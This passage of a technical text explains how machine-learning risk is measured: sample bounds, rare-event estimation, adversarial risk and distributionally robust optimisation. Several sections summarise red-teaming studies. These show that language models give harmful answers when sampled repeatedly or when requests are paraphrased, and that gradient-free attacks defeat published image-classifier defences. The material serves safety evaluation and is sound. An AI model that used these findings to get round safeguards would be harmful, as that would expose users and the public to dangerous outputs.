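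$$\Pr\Big(\max_{f \in \mathcal{H}} |\hat r(f) - r_{\text{exp}}(f;p)| > \varepsilon\Big) \;\leq\; 2\,|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is a uniform-convergence bound, meaning it covers all the candidates at once. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of $|\mathcal{H}|$. With the same margin and confidence as before, a million candidates require 87,522 examples, less than five times as many as a single model.

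The step from empirical to expected risk is now short. Let $\hat f$ be the candidate with the lowest empirical risk and $f_{\mathcal{H}}$ the one with the lowest expected risk. If every candidate's empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected risk, then

$$r_{\text{exp}}(\hat f;p) \;\leq\; \hat r(\hat f) + \varepsilon \;\leq\; \hat r(f_{\mathcal{H}}) + \varepsilon \;\leq\; r_{\text{exp}}(f_{\mathcal{H}};p) + 2\varepsilon.$$

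The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical risk. With 87,522 examples, the learner's error rate is therefore at most 0.02 above the best in the class. Hajek and Raginsky call this gap the estimation error. The best predictor in the class may still be poor, and they call the gap between its error rate and that of the best possible predictor the approximation error. Enlarging the class cannot increase the approximation error and may reduce it, but a larger class needs more data to keep the estimation error small.

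Most classes in use are infinite. For these, the bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis replace the number of candidates with a measure of how many ways the class can label a sample. Counting candidates still gives a rough estimate of how many examples are needed. If a computer stores each coefficient in 32 bits, the network with 11,116 coefficients from the previous section has $2^{355{,}712}$ versions, and the formula requires about 1.2 billion examples. This is far fewer than the $10^{160}$ samples needed for accuracy on every input.

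Large networks often do well on far fewer examples than such bounds require. Practitioners therefore estimate risk on a held-out set, where the bound for a fixed model applies. A separate difficulty is that minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so learners usually minimise a smoother loss instead.

### Equal error rates, different errors

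Many different error regions have probability 0.001 under $p$. The classifier on the unit square fails in a corner that has this probability and covers 1% of the area. If $p$ is spread evenly over the rest of the square, a second classifier that fails only in a small patch near the centre, also with probability 0.001, has an error region covering about 0.1% of the area. No test on examples from $p$, however large, can distinguish the two classifiers by their error rates. Under the uniform distribution, the first makes about ten times as many errors as the second. If every future input falls in the corner, their error rates are 100% and 0%.

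Training often has many solutions of this kind, and the one the learner reaches can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial coefficients and the order of the examples. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, but their accuracy varied more on tests that departed from it. For example, models that graded retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

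Inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some functions over others, determines which of such solutions it learns. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that this can happen even when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Where the density is low, the sample may contain no examples, and the inductive bias alone determines the model there. This also undermines the common safeguard of passing inputs near a classifier's decision boundary to a person. In a region without examples, the boundary's position isn't based on data, so distance from it is a poor measure of confidence. Varshney would have a person examine every rare combination of features.

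More recent evidence comes from language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They normally choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the models answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

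An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through errors alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but the totals probably include some false alarms.

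The same study also shows how much risk can change when a request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. No brute-force test could check the first number, but further sampling on the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers after few attempts. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users ask in their own words.

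### From error rates to failures

An error rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the uses are independent, the count will usually be within about 60 of that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability to estimate risk in deployment. It notes that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

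The tolerable failure rate is much lower for large services. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. On average it fails once a day, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%.

Whether 1,000 failures are tolerable depends on how harmful they are. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of events severe enough to count as harmful. By risk he means the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and by uncertainty he means ignorance of the probabilities. The usual loss depends only on the prediction and the correct output, so it gives a mistake the same value on every input, even if the mistake is harmless for one input and fatal for another. Varshney considers expected risk sufficient for low-stakes decisions such as choosing a news story for a web page, where the operator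 can measure average performance over billions of clicks. He does not consider it sufficient for applications such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, which have serious consequences for people and often involve few cases and doubtful training data.

One of Varshney's arguments is that expected risk is an average over infinitely many inputs, but a deployed system meets only finitely many, and its average loss on those can be much higher. For example, if a clinic uses a diagnostic model with an error rate of 0.001 on ten patients, the chance of at least one error is about 1%. If an error occurs, the clinic's error rate is at least 10%, a hundred times the expected risk. Varshney concludes that for a handful of patients the maximum error matters more than the average.

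The clinic cannot count on the average because having few patients makes its results more variable, though no worse on average. Each patient's chance of a wrong diagnosis is still one in a thousand, and the other 99% of such clinics see no errors at all. The case for looking at the maximum is stronger when nobody knows whether the clinic's patients resemble the training data, because then the one-in-a-thousand figure is itself in doubt. Varshney treats both problems together by describing the unknown conditions with a parameter. For each value of the parameter, he compares the model's risk with the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew that value, and he minimises or limits the largest ratio or difference between the two.

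### What can a clean test rule out?

With 1,000 draws from $p$, the test misses the corner of the unit square 37% of the time. More generally, a region of probability $\varepsilon$ escapes $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 2,995. A tester who sees no errors in 2,995 draws can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%.

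The same formula applies to the largest loss in a sample, whatever the scale of the losses. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived it in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997) for engineers who test a control system under randomly chosen conditions. Let $M$ be the largest of $N$ observed losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\big(\ell(f(x), f^*(x)) > M\big) \;\leq\; \varepsilon.$$

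To see why, let $t$ be the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee fails only if $M$ is below $t$, which means all $N$ losses are below $t$. Each loss is at least $t$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the chance that all $N$ are below $t$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

This argument holds whatever the number of input variables, the size of the domain or the smoothness of the model. But the bound limits only how often a new loss will exceed the observed maximum, not by how much. If the largest of 2,995 losses is 0.2, then with 95% confidence at most one input in a thousand has a larger loss. Those inputs might have a loss of 0.21 or of a million. Limiting the excess requires more information, such as how fast the loss can change between neighbouring inputs. The one-in-a-thousand limit also applies only to inputs drawn from $p$, and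 a covariate shift can make the high-loss inputs common.

The largest loss in a large deployment will almost certainly exceed the largest loss in testing, even without distribution shift. Suppose that no two losses are equal and that the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Then the largest loss overall is equally likely to fall at any position in the combined sequence. With 2,995 tests and a million uses, the probability that it falls in deployment is 1,000,000/1,002,995, or 99.7%.

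### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

Estimating how much worse requires an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first replace the yes-or-no outcome of each query with its elicitation probability $p_{\text{el}}$, the chance that a random response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that produced no harmful response in the test has such a probability, and if it is high, the query was a near miss.

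They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p_{\text{el}})$, and assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of the fraction $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The tail of the Gumbel distribution behaves this way, and the Gumbel is one of the three forms that the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws can approach. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting $S = 1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which they use as the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

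For instance, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The negative logarithm of this threshold falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 0.002, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 0.017.

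Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, they scored a request by the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. Across four models, they used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the maximum score among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

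The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually accurate but sometimes very wrong, perhaps because it extends a line through ten points far beyond them. Its estimates were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety.

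Jones and colleagues studied an increase in the number of queries, not covariate shift, since their evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can fail even without covariate shift. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

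The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Random variation in the top scores usually pushes it up, which fits the tendency Jones and colleagues found. A tail heavier than the assumed one pushes it down, as does a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 100. The forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts. A better forecasting method cannot solve this if scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones. The same problem arises when two target functions agree on the whole sample but differ elsewhere.

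Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small set that stands in for the evaluation and a large one that stands in for deployment. They train the model to reduce the forecast's error, but let each input affect training only when this lowers that input's risk score, so that training is less likely to make the model predictable by making it worse. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that has to avoid rare traps on a grid. On the toxic prompts, with a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training data presumably have to contain the rare kinds of input for this to work, so the method needs such examples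 in training instead of in testing.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Other researchers try to measure the probability of a rare failure directly. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ under which failures are common, and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for this. On the unit square, 1,000 draws from $p$ would estimate the corner's probability with a relative standard error of about 100%. If $q$ puts half of its probability on the corner, each draw that lands there has a weight of 0.002, and the relative standard error falls to about 3%. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that covers the failures, but choosing a useful $q$ requires some idea of where the failures are.

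*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with one that does not require finding a failure. The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal digits or English words, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token first. The true probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model $2^{16}$ times (65,536), while the researchers ran it $2^{32}$ times (about 4.3 billion) to estimate the true values. An event of probability $10^{-9}$ would occur only about four times in the larger sample, so the estimates for the rarest events are rough.

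The alternative approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network. The best version splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part across runs, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial states. The method can estimate the probability of an output that no run has produced. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, in which case the estimate is biased.

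Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation in these tests, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when it can't find an input that causes a failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function's output as random.

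Many of the estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison were exactly zero, which their measure of error could not handle. They therefore adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests on the same models and distributions with a measure of error that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

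Parulekar and Liu add a third method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of $10^{-9}$, for example, is the product of nine steps of probability 1/10. Their algorithm starts with a population of internal states and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It makes randomly varied copies of these, then repeats the selection with a higher threshold. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it mostly overestimated. It might be reasonable to prefer it in a safety audit for that reason. The new method also relies on an assumed distribution of internal states, and some of its worst underestimates occurred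 because that distribution fit poorly in the tails.

All these tests concern single tokens and artificial inputs. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to full responses to a fixed prompt. They shift the model's internal state to make harmful responses more likely, sample responses from this altered model, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. With 500 to 1,000 samples, their estimates matched brute-force estimates from 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals.

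They also used the estimates to predict the highest risk on new queries. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrased requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy case, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and with a random split most requests probably had paraphrases in both.

It may be possible to estimate an average without any sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) gives an algorithm for simple fully connected networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithm passes a summary of the distribution through the network layer by layer, including its mean, its covariances and some measures of departure from normality. For networks with four hidden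 layers of width 256, it was in some cases over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. When the average was the probability of an event, its advantage grew as the event became rarer. However, these were untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that such a summary could miss, and real inputs rarely have a distribution that anyone can write down.

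### Adversarial search gives a lower bound

Instead of estimating how often a model fails, a tester can search for the inputs on which it fails. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain what such a search can establish. They define the adversarial risk as the average, over inputs from the training distribution, of the largest loss within a small distance of each input:

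$$r_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(f(x'), f^*(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $N(x)$ is a neighbourhood of $x$ small enough that the correct output should not change within it. Because the tester searches only this neighbourhood, they already have the right label and do not have to search the whole domain.

The largest loss near any one input cannot exceed the largest loss in the domain, so the average of these local maxima cannot exceed it either. Adversarial risk is therefore at most the worst-case risk. For the classifier on the unit square, let the neighbourhood extend 0.05 in each direction, and suppose the correct class is the same throughout that part of the square. The adversarial risk is then the probability that an input falls in the corner or within 0.05 of it. This is about 0.014, well above the expected risk of 0.001 and far below the worst-case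 risk of 1.

In practice there is a second gap. Computing the local maximum exactly is usually intractable, so the tester runs a search algorithm, called an attack, and records the largest loss that it finds. This may be smaller than the true maximum:

$$\text{loss found by the attack} \;\leq\; r_{\text{adv}}(f) \;\leq\; r_{\text{wc}}(f).$$

The error rate on a held-out set overestimates expected risk about as often as it underestimates it, but a search that misses the worst-case input can only underestimate worst-case risk.

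Uesato and colleagues showed that this gap can be very large. They tested image classifiers with published defences against attacks that change each pixel slightly. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. A defence can block these attacks by making the gradient useless, without removing the classifier's errors. The researchers instead estimated the direction by trying random changes to the image. The accuracy of one defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to 0%, from 75% under the attack originally used to evaluate it. Another, for the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, fell from 75% to below 10%. A classifier trained directly on adversarial examples stayed close to its original 47%, though a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

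Under zero-one loss, a single confirmed error inside the domain proves that the worst-case risk is 1. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because an error may lie outside the neighbourhoods being searched or in a part of them that the algorithm did not reach. An upper bound requires reasoning about untested inputs. Some verification methods obtain one by replacing the search for the largest loss with an easier problem whose answer is at least as large. If that answer is small, the loss is small throughout the neighbourhood. This guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs, which are a tiny part of most domains.

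## How is risk measured over distributions close to the training data?

A user who expects future inputs to differ from the training data, but not without limit, needs a measure between expected risk and worst-case risk. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the family of test distributions to guard against. The robust risk of a model is its largest expected risk over that family:

$$r_{\text{rob}}(f; \mathcal{Q}) = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ell(f(x), f^*(x))\big].$$

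Training a model to minimise this quantity is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $p$, robust risk equals expected risk. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, describe empirical risk minimisation as the case where the family contains only the empirical distribution of the sample. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on the domain, robust risk equals worst-case risk. Adding distributions to the family can raise robust risk but never lower it.

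A common way to build a family between these limits is to take every distribution within some radius of $p$. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) states that, for a finite set of outcomes, this family contains only $p$ at radius zero and expands to include every distribution as the radius grows. At radii in between, the choice of distance measure strongly affects which distributions the family includes.

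### Capping the density ratio

Suppose that no input can become more than 20 times as common in use as it was in training. The family then contains every distribution $q$ with $q(x)/p(x) \leq 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 5%. The worst distribution in it makes the inputs with the highest losses 20 times as common as they were under $p$. Inputs that made up 5% of the probability mass under $p$ then make up all of it, so the robust risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of the mass of $p$. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, which Holland and Tanabe describe as central to managing financial risk.

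For the classifier on the unit square, the error region $E$ has probability 0.001 under $p$. The worst 5% of the mass consists of that 0.1%, with a loss of 1, and another 4.9% with a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The uniform distribution $u$ belongs to this family because it makes the corner only 10 times as common as $p$ does, and its error rate of 0.01 is below the bound of 0.02.

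As Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) explain in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, $q$ satisfies the cap exactly when $p$ is a mixture in which $q$ has weight at least $\alpha$. CVaR at 5% therefore bounds the average loss in every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the training population, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. A hospital could use it to protect patient groups that it cannot identify.

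To compute CVaR, a learner does not have to search over distributions. Write $\ell(x)$ for the model's loss at $x$, and $(t)_+$ for $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any threshold $\eta$ and any $q$ in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] \;\leq\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_q\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \;\leq\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big].$$

The second step uses the cap on the density ratio. When $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest, both inequalities become equalities for the worst $q$, so CVaR is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all $\eta$. The learner can minimise that expression over the model and $\eta$ together. Because the expression is an average over $p$, stochastic gradient methods, which update the model using a few random examples at a time, work as usual.

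*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies a more direct method. At each step, it draws a small batch of examples, finds the worst weights within the batch, and updates the model with those weights. The robust risk computed from a batch is, on average, an underestimate. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the CVaR of a batch of 10 is its largest loss. For the classifier on the unit square, this averages about 0.01, half the true value. In a batch of 100, no example can have more than a fifth of the weight, and the average is very close to 0.02. Levy and colleagues prove that the underestimate shrinks at least as fast as $(\alpha n)^{-1/2}$ for batches of size $n$.

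"Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization" studies training to minimize CVaR at level $\alpha$, the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. For convex losses, it shows that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest CVaR takes on the order of $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient computations, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary training takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so training at a level of 5% takes roughly 20 times as many. The number of gradient computations does not depend on the number of training examples or parameters. In experiments with linear models on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, the paper's methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that process the whole training set at every step.

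### KL balls

The cap is a hard limit on every input. A KL ball instead limits the divergence as a whole, so a small region can become hundreds of times as common if the rest of the distribution hardly changes. The family contains every $q$ with $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \leq \rho$, and its robust risk has a short formula:

$$\sup_{q:\, D_{\text{KL}}(q\|p) \leq \rho} \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{ \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] + \lambda\rho \Big\}.$$

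To derive it, choose any $\lambda > 0$ and let $p_\lambda$ be the distribution whose density is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\ell(x)/\lambda}$. This makes high-loss inputs more common, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the change more extreme. Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

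The left-hand side cannot be negative. Since $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at most $\rho$, rearranging shows that $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ never exceeds the expression in braces. If some $\lambda$ satisfies $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) = \rho$, then $q = p_\lambda$ attains the bound for that $\lambda$. If $\rho$ is too large for any such $\lambda$ to exist, the robust risk is the largest loss that $p$ can produce, which is the limit of the expression as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

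Under zero-one loss, $p_\lambda$ multiplies the density by one constant on the error region and by another elsewhere. The robust risk is then the largest number $s$ that satisfies

$$s \log\frac{s}{p(E)} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p(E)} \;\leq\; \rho.$$

With $p(E) = 0.001$ and a radius of 1 nat, $s$ is about 0.22. The worst distribution makes the corner 221 times as common and everything else 22% less common. At a radius of $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats, the worst distribution can put all its probability on the corner, so the robust risk reaches 1.

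In training, the formula amounts to weighting each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ and adjusting $\lambda$ until the weighted sample is at distance $\rho$ from the unweighted one.

### Other f-divergences

KL divergence belongs to the class of f-divergences, which measure distance by the average of a convex function of the density ratio:

$$D_\varphi(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\right], \qquad \varphi(1) = 0.$$

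KL divergence corresponds to $\varphi(t) = t\log t - t + 1$. Another popular choice is $\varphi(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the χ² divergence. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) use a general formula for the robust risk over such a ball, due to Ben-Tal and Shapiro:

$$\inf_{\lambda \geq 0,\; \eta}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\lambda\, \varphi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] + \lambda\rho + \eta \right\}, \qquad \varphi^*(s) = \sup_t \{st - \varphi(t)\}.$$

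For KL divergence, $\varphi^*(s) = e^s - 1$, and minimising over $\eta$ recovers the log-exponential formula. For the χ² divergence, the risk is the minimum over $\eta$ of $\eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}$, which resembles CVaR but squares the amount by which each loss exceeds $\eta$. One very large loss can therefore matter more than several moderate ones.

The choice of $\varphi$ determines how much rare errors count. The table compares the classifier on the unit square with one whose error region is a thousand times less likely.

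| Measure | $p(E) = 0.001$ | $p(E) = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| χ² ball, radius 1 | 0.046 | 0.0014 |
| KL ball, radius 1 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| Worst-case risk | 1 | 1 |

Making errors a thousand times rarer divides CVaR by a thousand but divides the KL measure by only about 2.3. This is because $t \log t$ grows only slightly faster than $t$, so a distribution within the KL radius can have a huge density ratio on a tiny region. The error region would need a probability of about $10^{-24}$ to bring the KL measure down to 0.02.

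### How many samples does a wider family need?

A learner has to estimate robust risk from a sample, and the table shows why this becomes harder as the family of distributions widens. A sample of a million examples has a 37% chance of missing an error region of probability one in a million. Missing it makes the estimate too low by a negligible 0.00002 for CVaR, but by 0.095 for the KL ball.

Duchi and Namkoong prove a general version of this. If $\varphi(t)$ grows like $t^k$ for some $k > 1$, the gap between the learned model's robust risk and the best achievable one shrinks as

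$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and no learner can do better in the worst case. For the χ² divergence $k = 2$, so the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$ and halving the gap takes four times as much data. With $k = 1.5$, it takes 8 times as much, and with $k = 1.25$, 32 times. The family widens as $k$ falls towards 1, and KL divergence is the limit, where the theorem no longer gives a rate.

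For a given type of ball, the number of examples needed also depends on the radius. According to Levy and colleagues, Duchi and Namkoong's analysis of the χ² ball requires on the order of $\rho^2 d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples for a model with $d$ parameters, so doubling the radius quadruples the sample. For CVaR, *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2020) bounds the gap between empirical and true values for all models in a class at once. The bound is $1/\alpha$ times the corresponding bound for expected loss. At a level of 5% it is 20 times as wide, and restoring the original margin of error takes 400 times as many examples. Because this is an upper bound, the number actually required may well be lower. The paper's bound also covers the log-exponential measure with a fixed $\lambda$, where the factor is $e^{1/\lambda}$ for losses between 0 and 1. The factor is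 roughly 280 at the value of $\lambda$ that solves the unit-square example, about 0.18.

All these results concern a loss that enough examples from the training distribution can reveal. If $p$ gives the corner zero probability, so does every $q$ in a KL or χ² ball around $p$, and so does every $q$ that obeys a cap on the density ratio. The robust risk is then 0 at every radius, even though the classifier is wrong on the whole corner. The KL ball that Loukas and colleagues centre on the uniform distribution does include distributions that give the corner some probability, but a ball centred on $p$ can include them only if it uses another kind of distance.

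### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart inputs are, and not on density ratios. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p, q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the ways of pairing inputs drawn from $p$ with inputs drawn from $q$, and $d$ is a distance on the domain. A ball of radius $\delta$ contains every $q$ with $W(p,q) \leq \delta$. Such a $q$ can put probability on inputs that $p$ never produces, provided that they are close enough to inputs that it does produce.

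Suppose a Wasserstein ball on the unit square has radius 0.05, distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, and $p$ is uniform outside the corner. The worst distribution in the ball moves the nearest probability into the corner. Moving everything within about 0.38 of the corner uses up the whole radius and raises the error rate to about 0.22, which happens to equal the figure for the KL ball of radius 1. If $p$ gives the corner no probability, the Wasserstein figure is still about 0.22, but the KL figure drops to 0.

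Conversely, a Wasserstein ball leaves out distributions that a KL ball includes. A test distribution spread evenly over the left half of the square has a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats from $p$, but turning $p$ into it requires moving probability an average distance of 0.25. In the hospital example, a clinic with far more elderly patients may be close to the hospital in KL divergence but far from it in Wasserstein distance.

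Wasserstein balls also cover the small changes to individual inputs that adversarial testing looks for. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that moving every input by at most $\delta$ produces a distribution within distance $\delta$ of the original. Adversarial risk is therefore at most the robust risk over the ball. The gap can be large, because the ball limits only the average movement. With the same limit of 0.05 on the unit square, the adversarial risk is about 0.014, but the robust risk is 0.22 because a fifth of the inputs can move much further while the rest stay in place.

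The robust risk again has a dual formula, which Tu and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\inf_{\lambda \geq 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \lambda\, d(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each training input, the learner searches for the point that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times its distance from the input, then trains on the points it finds. Duchi and Namkoong object that this search is tractable only in restrictive cases and remains computationally demanding. One remedy is to replace the maximum with a log-exponential average over random displacements, which is easier to compute.

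Computing $\ell(x')$ also requires the correct output at $x'$, which the training data don't include. Tu and colleagues use the label of the original input, which is reasonable if the inputs move very little, but inputs that move 0.38 across a unit square may well end up in another class. A similar mismatch between labels and shifted inputs made ordinary adversarial training fail in Imaizumi's regression problem.

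### Does a Wasserstein guarantee suffer from high dimension?

Researchers often use Wasserstein balls just to bound the expected risk under $p$, rather than to account for covariate shift. They centre the ball on the sample and make it large enough to contain $p$, so the robust risk is an upper bound. However, in $d$ dimensions, the distance between the sample and $p$ typically shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so with ten input variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many examples. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this rate cannot be improved in general, and uses assumptions about which variables cause which to get smaller balls.

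A guarantee only requires the robust risk to exceed the expected risk for the models under consideration, which are far fewer than all possible functions, so the ball does not have to contain $p$. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2025) proves that a radius of $K/\sqrt{n}$ achieves this for every model in the class at once, with high probability. Halving the radius then takes four times as much data in any dimension. The proof assumes a bounded, closed domain and continuous losses, and the constant $K$ depends on the model class, the domain and $p$, so it may be large. Earlier exact results, including those in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023), required smooth losses, while Le and Malick's result covers neural networks with kinked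 activations such as ReLU.

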